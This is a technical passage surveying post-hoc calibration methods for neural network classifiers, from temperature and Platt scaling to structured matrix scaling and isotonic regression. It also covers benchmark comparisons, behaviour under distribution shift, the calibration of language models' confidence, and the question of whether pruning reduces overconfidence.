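Suppose every calibration input has the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the true class is the first for 80% of them, the second for 12% and the third for 8%. The NLL is 0.746 at $T = 1$ and 0.636 at $T = 1.67$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. The NLL is lowest where the average logit of the true classes equals the average logit expected under the predicted probabilities. The true classes have an average logit of 0.8 × 4 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.32. The expected average is 3.79 at $T = 1$ and 3.31 at $T = 1.67$, so the best temperature is just below 1.67.

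The slope always increases with $1/T$, so a program can find where it equals zero by repeatedly halving an interval, as Berta and colleagues do in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, found that the original code from Guo and colleagues had a convergence problem, which has since been fixed. Older studies that relied on that code may have used a poor temperature.

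Minimising NLL can repair a network's calibration even though the network was itself trained by minimising NLL. Mattei and Loureiro suggest that the network, with its many weights, has probably overfitted its training data, while a single number fitted on fresh data is unlikely to overfit. They add that theoretical work on large models points to a more complicated explanation.

The fit breaks down if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. This can happen by chance when the set is small. For example, a network with 98% accuracy has a 13% chance of getting 100 out of 100 examples right. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies, forbidding temperatures below 1 and slightly smoothing the labels.

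Temperature scaling can be done without the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Its main limitation is that it applies the same correction to every class. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied it to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Afterwards, the network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but its probabilities for one class were still wrong in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were wrong in the opposite direction.

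### Platt, beta and quadratic scaling

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. If $z$ is the positive class's logit minus the negative one's, the probability of the positive class is $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The main parametric corrections are:

| Method | Corrected probability | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(\alpha z)$, with $\alpha = 1/T$ | 1 |
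| Platt scaling | $\sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$ | 2 |
| Beta calibration | $\sigma(a \log p - b \log(1-p) + c)$ | 3 |
| Quadratic scaling | $\sigma(\gamma z^2 + \alpha z + \beta)$ | 3 |

*Structured Matrix Scaling* derives three of these formulas from one simple model. Suppose $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean $m_+$ and standard deviation $s_+$ for positive cases, and one with mean $m_-$ and standard deviation $s_-$ for negative cases. Bayes' rule then gives a true probability of exactly $\sigma(\gamma z^2 + \alpha z + \beta)$, with

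$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2s_-^2} - \frac{1}{2s_+^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m_+}{s_+^2} - \frac{m_-}{s_-^2}$$

and a constant $\beta$ that also depends on how common each class is. If both distributions have the same spread, $\gamma$ is zero and Platt scaling is the exact correction. Temperature scaling is exact if $\beta$ is zero as well, for example when the classes are equally common and their means are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Real logits need not be normal, so these conditions only suggest when each method should do well.

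**Platt scaling** adds a constant $\beta$ that raises or lowers the log-odds of every input, which corrects a classifier that gives the positive class too much probability overall. The shift can move inputs across the 0.5 threshold, so accuracy may change. John Platt designed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. According to *CalArena* (Berta et al.), the scikit-learn library applies the formula to $p$ instead of $z$. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that no choice of parameters in that version leaves already calibrated probabilities unchanged. For example, the curve $\sigma(4p - 2)$ has the same value and slope as the correct output, $p$, at $p = 0.5$, but it turns 0.99 into 0.88.

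**Beta calibration** can correct the two ends of the scale differently, because $a$ matters most when $p$ is near 0 and $b$ when $p$ is near 1. It is named after the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, because it assumes that the probabilities within each class follow a beta distribution. Setting $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $a = b$, the method becomes Platt scaling on the logits, and also fixing $c$ at zero gives temperature scaling (*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026)). Beta calibration can fit only certain shapes of curve, so Silva Filho and colleagues suggest a method without a fixed formula for classifiers that need a more complicated correction.

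**Quadratic scaling** lets the two classes have different spreads, but a quadratic curve always has a turning point. With $m_+ = 2$, $m_- = -2$, $s_+ = 1$, $s_- = 2$ and equally common classes, the corrected probability rises until $z$ is about 3.3 and then falls. The fall is correct in this model because the widely spread negative class produces more of the extreme logits. With real data, a curve fitted mainly to moderate logits could also turn where there are few examples to check it, giving the network's most confident predictions lower probabilities than less confident ones.

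### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

With more than two classes, a calibration method can adjust each class separately or let one class's score affect another's probability. Here $z$ is the vector of logits and $p$ is the vector of probabilities.

| Method | Corrected probabilities | Fitted numbers | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\text{softmax}(z/T)$ | 1 | 1 |
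| Ensemble temperature scaling | $w_1\,\text{softmax}(z/T) + w_2\,p + w_3/K$ | 3 | 3 |
| Vector scaling | $\text{softmax}(a \odot z + b)$ | $2K$ | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$ | $K(K+1)$ | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | $\text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$ | $K(K+1)$ | 10,100 |

**Vector scaling** gives each class its own multiplier and constant, so it can correct a network that favours some classes over others. It can't correct a confusion between two particular classes, and rare classes provide little data for fitting their multiplier and constant. When Guo and colleagues tried it, the multipliers came out nearly equal, so the method was almost the same as temperature scaling.

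**Matrix scaling** also lets each class's logit affect the probabilities of all the others, but it easily overfits. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues fitted its 10,100 parameters on only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling raised one network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, whereas temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

**Dirichlet calibration** extends beta calibration to many classes and applies a matrix $W$ to the log-probabilities instead of the logits. Kull and colleagues controlled overfitting by penalising the constants and the off-diagonal entries of $W$, which let the probability of one class affect that of another. On a network that reads house numbers, one such entry raised the probability of "2" whenever "8" had a high probability, and the network confused 2 with 8 in 26 fewer cases. Overfitting is still the usual failure when the penalty is too weak for the number of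 classes.

As this example shows, a matrix can change the predicted class, which can raise or lower accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$ that never changes the predicted class, whatever the logits. Any other matrix with this property differs from temperature scaling only by adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax output. A more flexible method that always preserves accuracy must therefore be nonlinear.

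**Ensemble temperature scaling** takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and the uniform value $1/K$, with non-negative weights that sum to one. According to *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), its designers wanted more flexibility than a single temperature offers while preserving accuracy and needing little data. The original and temperature-scaled probabilities rank the classes in the same order, and adding a constant doesn't change that order, so the predicted class stays the same. The uniform part guarantees every class a probability of at least $w_3/K$, where $w_3$ is the weight on the uniform value, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. But like temperature scaling, the method can't correct one class differently from another.

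### Structured matrix scaling

Structured matrix scaling has as many adjustable numbers as matrix scaling, but it uses them only as far as the calibration data justify. It first applies ordinary temperature scaling. It then applies a matrix correction to the logarithms of the resulting probabilities, with

$$W = I + \text{diag}(v) + M$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts the $K$ diagonal entries and $M$ contains the $K(K-1)$ off-diagonal ones. The fit minimises the NLL plus a penalty on each group of numbers. In its simplest form, the total is

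$$\text{NLL} + \lambda_b\frac{K}{n}\|b\|^2 + \lambda_v\frac{K}{n}\|v\|^2 + \lambda_M\frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2$$

where $n$ is the size of the calibration set and the three $\lambda$ values set the overall strength of each penalty.

With 100 classes and 5,000 calibration examples, $K/n$ is 0.02 and $K(K-1)/n$ is 1.98, so the penalty on the off-diagonal entries is 99 times as strong if the $\lambda$ values are equal. When data are scarce, the penalties push $b$, $v$ and $M$ towards zero, leaving only temperature scaling. With more data, the fit can include a separate correction for each class, as in vector scaling, and then model confusions between classes.

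The initial temperature scaling brings the logits of different networks to a similar scale. Without it, the same correction would require larger changes in $W$ for a network with small logits, and the penalty on those changes would be larger.

The method's main weakness is that it takes a lot of computation to fit when there are many classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it has about a million parameters, and *CalArena* leaves it out of that comparison because fitting would take too long. The method also omits the quadratic terms that the normal model requires when the classes have different spreads. Including them would raise the number of parameters to $K^3 + K^2 + K$, or about a million for only 100 classes.

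### Histogram binning, isotonic regression, Venn-Abers and splines

The remaining methods fit the shape of the correction to the data. They apply to two classes, or to one class against all the others.

**Histogram binning** divides the calibration examples into bins by predicted probability and replaces every probability in a bin with one number, the share of positive examples in that bin. Narrow bins contain few examples, so their values are noisy, while wide bins give the same output to inputs that had different predicted probabilities.

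**Isotonic regression** chooses the bins from the data. Among all step functions that never decrease, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. Five examples are enough to show how it works:

| Predicted probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The label drops from 1 to 0 between the confidence scores 0.4 and 0.5, so the algorithm pools those two examples and assigns both the average of their labels, 0.5. It repeats this until no decrease remains. The number of steps in the fitted function depends on the data, so the method has no fixed number of parameters.

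The example also shows two typical failures. The inputs 0.4 and 0.5 now get the same probability. The outputs of exactly 0 and 1 are a more serious problem, because a single new case that contradicts one of them makes the NLL infinite. A variant called centered isotonic regression solves the first problem by drawing straight lines between the centres of the steps, so that 0.4 and 0.5 get different outputs.

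**Venn-Abers calibration** makes the uncertainty of the fit visible. For each new input, it adds that input to the calibration set with label 0 and fits an isotonic regression, then does the same with label 1. This gives two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$. With the five examples above and a new prediction of 0.8, they are 0.5 and 1. A standard formula merges them into one number:

$$\frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

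Plain isotonic regression would output 1 for this input, based on two examples. Venn-Abers calibration still has flat steps because it gives the same output for any two new predictions that fall between the same neighbouring calibration examples.

**Spline calibration** fits a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the curve's bending, $\lambda \int S''(x)^2\,dx$. The curve follows the noise if $\lambda$ is too small and misses real features of the miscalibration if $\lambda$ is too large.

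A second spline method uses cumulative counts, which are less noisy. Let $h(t)$ be the share of all calibration examples that are positive and among the lowest fraction $t$ of predictions. If moving from $t = 0.50$ to $t = 0.51$ adds 1% of the examples and 70% of them are positive, $h$ rises by 0.007, a slope of 0.7. The slope of $h$ is therefore the corrected probability. The method fits a spline to $h$ by least squares and takes the spline's derivative, but the fit does not guarantee a slope between 0 and 1.

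### Using binary methods with many classes

Any binary method can handle $K$ classes by treating each class as a separate question, such as "cat or not cat". This approach, called one-versus-rest, fits $K$ binary corrections and divides the corrected scores by their sum so that they add up to one. With Platt scaling, it fits $2K$ parameters in total.

Dividing the probabilities by their sum can undo part of the correction. If the separate corrections give three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 1.2 and the final probabilities are about 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. The first class ends up at 0.50 even if 0.6 was correct. The predicted class can also change, because each class gets its own correction.

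The approach also needs a lot of data. A calibration set of 5,000 images with 100 equally common classes has only about 50 positive examples per class, which is very few for a method that has to learn the shape of a curve.

### What post-hoc calibration can't do

No correction of this kind can reduce refinement error. The proof by Berta and colleagues in *Rethinking Early Stopping* takes only a few steps:

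1. The refinement error of a classifier $f$ is the lowest expected score that any function of its outputs can achieve.
2. Suppose a calibration method has already applied a function $g$, and some further function $h$ then corrects the result. The final output is $h(g(f(x)))$.
3. Applying $g$ and then $h$ is itself one function of $f(x)$, so step 1 already considered it. Starting from $g(f(x))$ therefore offers no options that $f(x)$ didn't, and the lowest achievable score can't be lower than before.
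4. If $g$ is injective, meaning that it never gives two different outputs of $f$ the same value, it loses nothing. The function $h$ can first reverse $g$ and then apply any correction at all, so the refinement error stays exactly the same.

Temperature scaling is injective at every finite temperature. Histogram binning and isotonic regression usually aren't, because they map whole ranges of probabilities to the same value. Quadratic scaling isn't injective if the network's logits fall on both sides of the quadratic's turning point.

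The extreme case is a constant predictor, which ignores the input and always reports the overall class frequencies. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives half its inputs a probability of 0.9, and 80% of those are positive. It gives the other half 0.6, and 50% of those are positive. Overall, 65% of inputs are positive. The Brier score, summed over both classes, splits as follows:

| Probabilities for the two halves | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
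|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (uncorrected) | 0.020 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 (each half corrected) | 0 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 (constant) | 0 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Both corrections give perfect calibration, but the constant one makes the Brier score worse than no correction because it no longer separates the two halves. Histogram binning also produces a constant predictor if it uses a single bin, as does ensemble temperature scaling if all the weight goes to the uniform part.

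Accuracy can still improve while refinement error stays the same. When Dirichlet calibration reduced the confusion between 2 and 8, it added no information about the images. The network's probabilities already contained a pattern that distinguished some of those digits, but picking the class with the highest probability didn't use it.

The limit applies only to corrections that use the network's outputs alone. Some methods described by Mattei and Loureiro use a second neural network to choose the temperature for each input. If that network uses the input itself or the first network's internal layers, it can add information and reduce refinement error. Raw logits can also contain slightly more information than probabilities, because softmax gives the same result when all the logits rise by the same amount. This difference seems to matter little in practice. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues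 tested temperature, vector and matrix scaling on image classifiers and found that log-probabilities were never significantly worse than logits.

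## Which post-hoc methods work best

Temperature scaling became the standard method after Guo and colleagues compared it with five alternatives in 2017. They tested 15 image classifiers and four text classifiers, most of which had an ECE between 4% and 10% before correction. These are some of their results, as ECE in percent with 15 bins:

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix |
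|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 | did not converge |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 21.1 |
| Averaging network, news articles | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image classifiers and none of the text classifiers, but it was the only method within one percentage point of the best in all 19 cases. It was also the fastest to fit, taking a fraction of a second. It couldn't reduce accuracy, whereas the binning methods often did.

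Temperature scaling doesn't help every network. It raised the ECE of one of the text classifiers from an already low 0.85% to 0.91%. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) found something similar on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 4.16% to 1.14%, but slightly raised it for three of the five versions trained with methods meant to improve calibration, in one case from 0.60% to 0.70%. Differences this small could easily be noise, but they suggest that a well-calibrated network has little to gain.

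### The CalArena benchmark

*CalArena*, by Berta and colleagues, is a much larger comparison, with 1,791 experiments that each pair a dataset with a trained model. Most use tabular data, such as medical or financial records. The "classical" tabular models include logistic regression and boosted decision trees, and the "advanced" ones are recent neural networks designed for tables. The vision models range from older convolutional networks to vision transformers. Berta and colleagues fitted each calibration method on a model's validation predictions and scored it on the test predictions.

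They measured post-hoc improvement, the amount by which a correction $g$ lowers the Brier score of a classifier $f$:

$$\Phi(g) = \text{Brier}(f) - \text{Brier}(g \circ f)$$

No function of a classifier's outputs can lower refinement error, so a post-hoc method can improve on them only by lowering calibration error. If the method also gives the same score to inputs that the classifier scored differently, any resulting increase in refinement error reduces the improvement.

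Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by win rate, which is the share of the other methods that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over all the experiments. The uncorrected model counts as one of the methods. The main multiclass comparisons include 20 methods, so one that always beats 18 of the other 19 has a win rate of about 95%.

| Task | Experiments | Uncorrected model | Best method |
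|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, classical tabular | 832 | about 50% | about 60% (spline, quadratic and beta nearly level) |
| Two classes, advanced tabular | 314 | under 50% | over 70% (the same three) |
| Two classes, vision | 13 | under 20% | over 80% (Platt scaling on logits) |
| Many classes, classical tabular | 520 | under 50% | almost 70% (structured matrix scaling) |
| Many classes, vision | 20 | under 20% | about 95% (structured matrix scaling) |

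Recalibration clearly helps vision models but makes little difference for classical tabular models with two classes. For those tabular models, the best method lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0036, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The gains were smaller still for advanced tabular models with many classes, where no method improved the Brier score by more than 0.0003 on average.

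The remaining eight experiments use ImageNet and leave out structured matrix scaling. Ensemble temperature scaling won nearly every comparison there, but its lead depends on the score. It lowered the Brier score more than ordinary temperature scaling did (by 0.0042 versus 0.0032) but lowered NLL less (by 0.026 versus 0.040).

Win rates don't show how large the differences are. These are the average changes for the 20 multiclass vision experiments outside ImageNet:

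| Method | Fall in Brier score | Fall in ECE (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 8.9 | +0.8 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 8.5 | +0.6 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 0.042 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.001 | 3.1 | −1.3 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −0.051 | 6.7 | −10.9 |
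| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −4.2 | −4.4 |

Temperature scaling achieves about four fifths of the best method's Brier improvement and nearly all of its ECE improvement. Someone who uses only the top-label confidence therefore gains little from a more complicated method.

The remaining fifth could matter when comparing a dense network with a pruned one. On average, structured matrix scaling lowers the Brier score by about 0.011 more than temperature scaling does. If two networks differ by that much after temperature scaling, the cause may be leftover miscalibration rather than a difference in refinement. Repeating the comparison with structured matrix scaling would help tell these apart.

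### Why binning looks better on ECE than on the Brier score

On the classical two-class tasks, equal-mass histogram binning reduced ECE more than any other method, by 2.4 percentage points. It also raised the Brier score by 0.0044, the worst result of any method on that measure. Quadratic scaling ranked first on the Brier score but 13th on ECE.

Suppose, for example, that a yes-or-no classifier gives half its inputs a probability of 0.91, and 89% of them are positive. It gives the other half 0.99, and 97% of those are positive. Its ECE is 0.02. If histogram binning puts all these inputs in one bin, they all get 0.93, and the ECE drops to zero. The Brier score, summed over both classes, improves by 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 from the better calibration but worsens by 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 because both halves now get the same probability, so overall it is worse by 0.0024.

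Binning also suits ECE because it sets each bin's output to the positive rate observed in the calibration set, and ECE measures almost exactly that quantity on the test set. Binning also produces only a few distinct outputs, which leaves fewer ECE bins with very little data and so reduces ECE's upward bias.

Equal-mass binning on ImageNet was the most extreme case, lowering ECE by 2.8 points while accuracy fell by 74 points. Berta and colleagues used ten bins, so the top bin for "goldfish" contains a tenth of the calibration images. Only about one image in 1,000 shows a goldfish, so the positive rate in that bin can't exceed 1%, however confident the network was. An average image lands in the top bin of about 100 classes, and accuracy collapses because all of them end up with similar probabilities.

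Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections work better than binning. They cite centered isotonic regression, which replaces the flat steps of ordinary isotonic regression with sloping lines. It did better on the classical tabular tasks, where it lowered the Brier score by 0.0030 with two classes, compared with 0.0023 for the ordinary version. But ordinary isotonic regression improved slightly more on average on the vision tasks outside ImageNet. When a model is badly miscalibrated, correcting its scores can help more than losing some of the distinctions between them hurts.

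### Why matrix and Dirichlet scaling do poorly

Structured matrix scaling does well, but ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration do not, although all three have $K(K+1)$ parameters. Across the tabular and vision tasks, the latter two hardly improved on temperature scaling's win rate, and on the vision tasks their average Brier scores were far worse. The two measures differ because one disastrous fit can greatly worsen an average but counts as only one experiment in a win rate. Matrix scaling increased NLL by an average of 7.6 on the vision tasks, which is equivalent to dividing every true class's probability by about 2,000.

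The cause is overfitting. Structured matrix scaling adapts its penalties to each dataset, but Berta and colleagues used one fixed penalty strength for Dirichlet calibration in their benchmark. Kull and colleagues designed Dirichlet calibration with a tunable penalty, so the benchmark may underrate it.

The number of classes also affects the choice between multiclass and one-versus-rest methods. On tabular datasets with three classes, one-versus-rest spline calibration beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. Structured matrix scaling did better when the comparison included datasets with four to six classes.

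### How far the rankings generalise

CalArena's multiclass vision ranking, the most relevant one for pruned image classifiers, is based on 20 experiments with only six datasets. Its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the experiments as independent, though several share a dataset. Every method used fixed settings, and some might do better with tuning. The benchmark contains no language models, and Berta and colleagues list no pruned networks. They invented two of the top methods, structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, but the data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

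Other studies have found that different methods work best. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared four methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Splines and a form of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class gave lower ECE than temperature scaling on all six. One-versus-rest isotonic regression made ImageNet predictions worse in CalArena, but that version fits a separate curve for each of the 1,000 classes. On four sets of medical images, *Beyond Overconfidence* found that ordinary and ensemble temperature scaling were the most reliable.

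Temperature scaling did badly in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which tested five models that predict which customers will leave a phone company. Isotonic regression worked best for four of them. Some of the models had been trained to give extra weight to the rarer class, which pushed their probabilities towards both extremes. Such weighting also makes a model overestimate the probability of the rare class, and a single temperature can't correct an error that always favours the same class.

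### Whether post-hoc calibration helps all networks equally

If recalibration removed a similar share of every network's calibration error, the network with the lower ECE beforehand would usually still have the lower ECE afterward. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image classifiers. The full study covers 117,702 networks, but this test used only the part with 6,466 distinct architectures, built by choosing different operations for the same basic template.

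On CIFAR-10, the networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling had a rank correlation close to zero, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, on a small version of ImageNet and among the 1,000 most accurate networks. A network's ECE rank before temperature scaling was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank afterwards. If the same holds for pruned networks, a study that reports only ECE before recalibration can't show whether pruning still helps after it.

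After temperature scaling, all the errors are small, so the ranking of networks may depend mostly on noise. It therefore doesn't show that the better-calibrated networks respond worse to scaling. Tao and colleagues found signs of this noise. The average ECE after scaling was about twice as high with 100 bins as with fewer bins, and about five times as high with 500. The rankings with 100 and 500 bins barely agreed. ECE before scaling changed much less with the number of bins.

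The experiment used only temperature scaling, and it compared the rankings by ECE instead of a proper score.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Post-hoc calibration assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration set. In a large 2019 study, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), they found that post-hoc calibration falls short under distribution shift, while ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, stay better calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that calibration in that study got worse even where the networks kept some of their accuracy.

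A temperature fitted on clean data corrects only the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean data. Whether it helps on shifted data depends on the direction of that gap, as two invented networks show:

| | Overconfident network | Underconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data: confidence, accuracy | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Effect of the fitted temperature | lowers confidence | raises confidence |
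| Shifted data: accuracy | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Shifted data: confidence without correction | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Shifted data: confidence with correction | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gap without and with correction | 0.24, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.13 |

The correction halves the first network's error but leaves it overconfident. It makes the second network much worse, because that network's low original confidence scores happened to suit the shifted data.

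Hekler and colleagues observed both patterns. They fitted their corrections on clean ImageNet images and tested them on images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, a recent network that was underconfident on clean images, by 0.018 and 0.034. The other three methods also raised its ECE. On two sets of naturally shifted photographs, recalibration still helped two older networks, although less on the harder set. If pruning makes a network underconfident, a temperature fitted on clean data could make it overconfident when conditions change.

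*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images with simulated cloud. Temperature scaling worked on clear images, but at a medium level of cloud it left one model's ECE almost unchanged (0.403 with scaling, 0.400 without). In heavier cloud, it made ECE worse but still improved NLL. Whether a correction still appears to work after a shift in the data can therefore depend on the measure used.

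Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real shifts rather than artificially damaged images. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. In one task, the scanner changed between training and use. In others, the change was in the hospital laboratory's staining method or the location of the wildlife cameras.

The most effective change was adding unrelated images to the calibration set. For every task, these were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. They improved calibration on shifted data for every method tested, even when the task was reading mammograms. With the extra images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift, and there was no significant difference between methods.

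Adding the extra images often worsened calibration on unshifted data, as one would expect if they lower confidence overall, which helps on shifted data but may be too cautious elsewhere. It also made ensembles worse in many cases. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging the predictions.

A pruned network and its dense original can respond differently to the same shift in the data, so comparing them only on clean data can't show which would be better calibrated when conditions change, even if both are recalibrated.

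### Recalibrating unpruned language models

Researchers mainly measure a language model's confidence by reading the probability it gives to an answer, such as option A or B, or by asking it to state its confidence as a number. The confidence is often too high with either method.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on deciding whether to flag a text as unsafe. The test had about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks. All six models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368 based on answer probabilities. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

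Temperature scaling didn't change which texts the models flagged. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, and its uncorrected ECE was 0.730 on harmless texts but 0.030 on harmful ones. Lowering its confidence makes its false alarms less misleading but doesn't reduce their number. Platt scaling could make the model flag fewer texts.

The size of the gain depends on the model. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), raising the temperature improved both the ECE and the Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Qwen2.5-72B's calibration was better to begin with and changed less.

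The extra constant in Platt scaling can make a large difference when models state their confidence in words or numbers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four methods on half the answers to several question sets and measured ECE on the other half:

| Model and question set | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
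| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling probably stalls at about 0.30 in the first two rows because, with two outcomes (correct and incorrect), a higher temperature moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 but its accuracy is only 0.20, the gap can't fall below 0.30. Platt scaling can lower the confidence to 0.20. But these ECE figures don't show whether the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

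*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective and Platt scaling consistently competitive. Histogram binning and isotonic regression gave ECEs within 0.03 of Platt scaling's. The paper argues that limiting the correction to one parameter is usually unnecessary, since Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case. The MMLU row above is a counterexample, but the difference is only 0.005.

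Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a model decide when to withhold an answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence of a model answering medical questions. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed confidences from the range 0.5–1.0 to 0.50–0.62. The ranking of answers by confidence didn't change, so a rule that withholds the least confident tenth would withhold the same answers as before.

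Language models may need few labelled examples for recalibration. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, isotonic regression or Platt scaling reduced ECE substantially with 50 examples. However, corrections fitted on one dataset or model worked unevenly on others. A correction fitted to a dense language model may therefore not suit the pruned version, so a fair comparison should fit a separate correction to each.

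## Why pruning might reduce overconfidence

Post-hoc calibration lowers an overconfident network's probabilities but leaves the network itself alone. Pruning changes the network, so it might remove the cause of the overconfidence. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Dense networks are overconfident.
2. Surplus capacity causes the overconfidence. Capacity is a network's ability to fit many different patterns, including accidental ones, and it tends to grow with the number of weights.
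3. Pruning removes this cause.
4. Confidence then falls by the right amount to match accuracy.

Each premise holds for some networks and fails for others. The fourth is the weakest, because ordinary pruning methods don't use confidence scores.

### Overconfidence in dense networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. By 2017, this was no longer true of the networks in common use. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old 5-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

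Later networks don't all follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Most were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but several recent families, including vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017. Two vision transformers of different sizes had ECEs of 0.010 and 0.017.

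One family in that study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was clearly underconfident. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the difference over all classes. Minderer and colleagues trained similar networks with different amounts of label smoothing and confirmed that it reduces confidence.

Hekler and colleagues found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). The researchers used networks that others had trained, so they couldn't tell whether the underconfidence came from the architecture, the large pretraining datasets or the heavy regularisation (measures that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely).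 After fine-tuning on four medical image datasets, however, ConvNeXt was better calibrated than the transformers.

The first premise therefore needs checking for each network and dataset. The experiments below mostly use older designs such as VGG and ResNet, which are more likely to be overconfident.

### How surplus capacity could cause overconfidence

Classifiers usually learn by minimising NLL on the training data. A network with enough capacity eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, but its NLL is still above zero. Training can then reduce NLL further by making the logits larger. Guo and colleagues propose that this is why larger networks are more overconfident.

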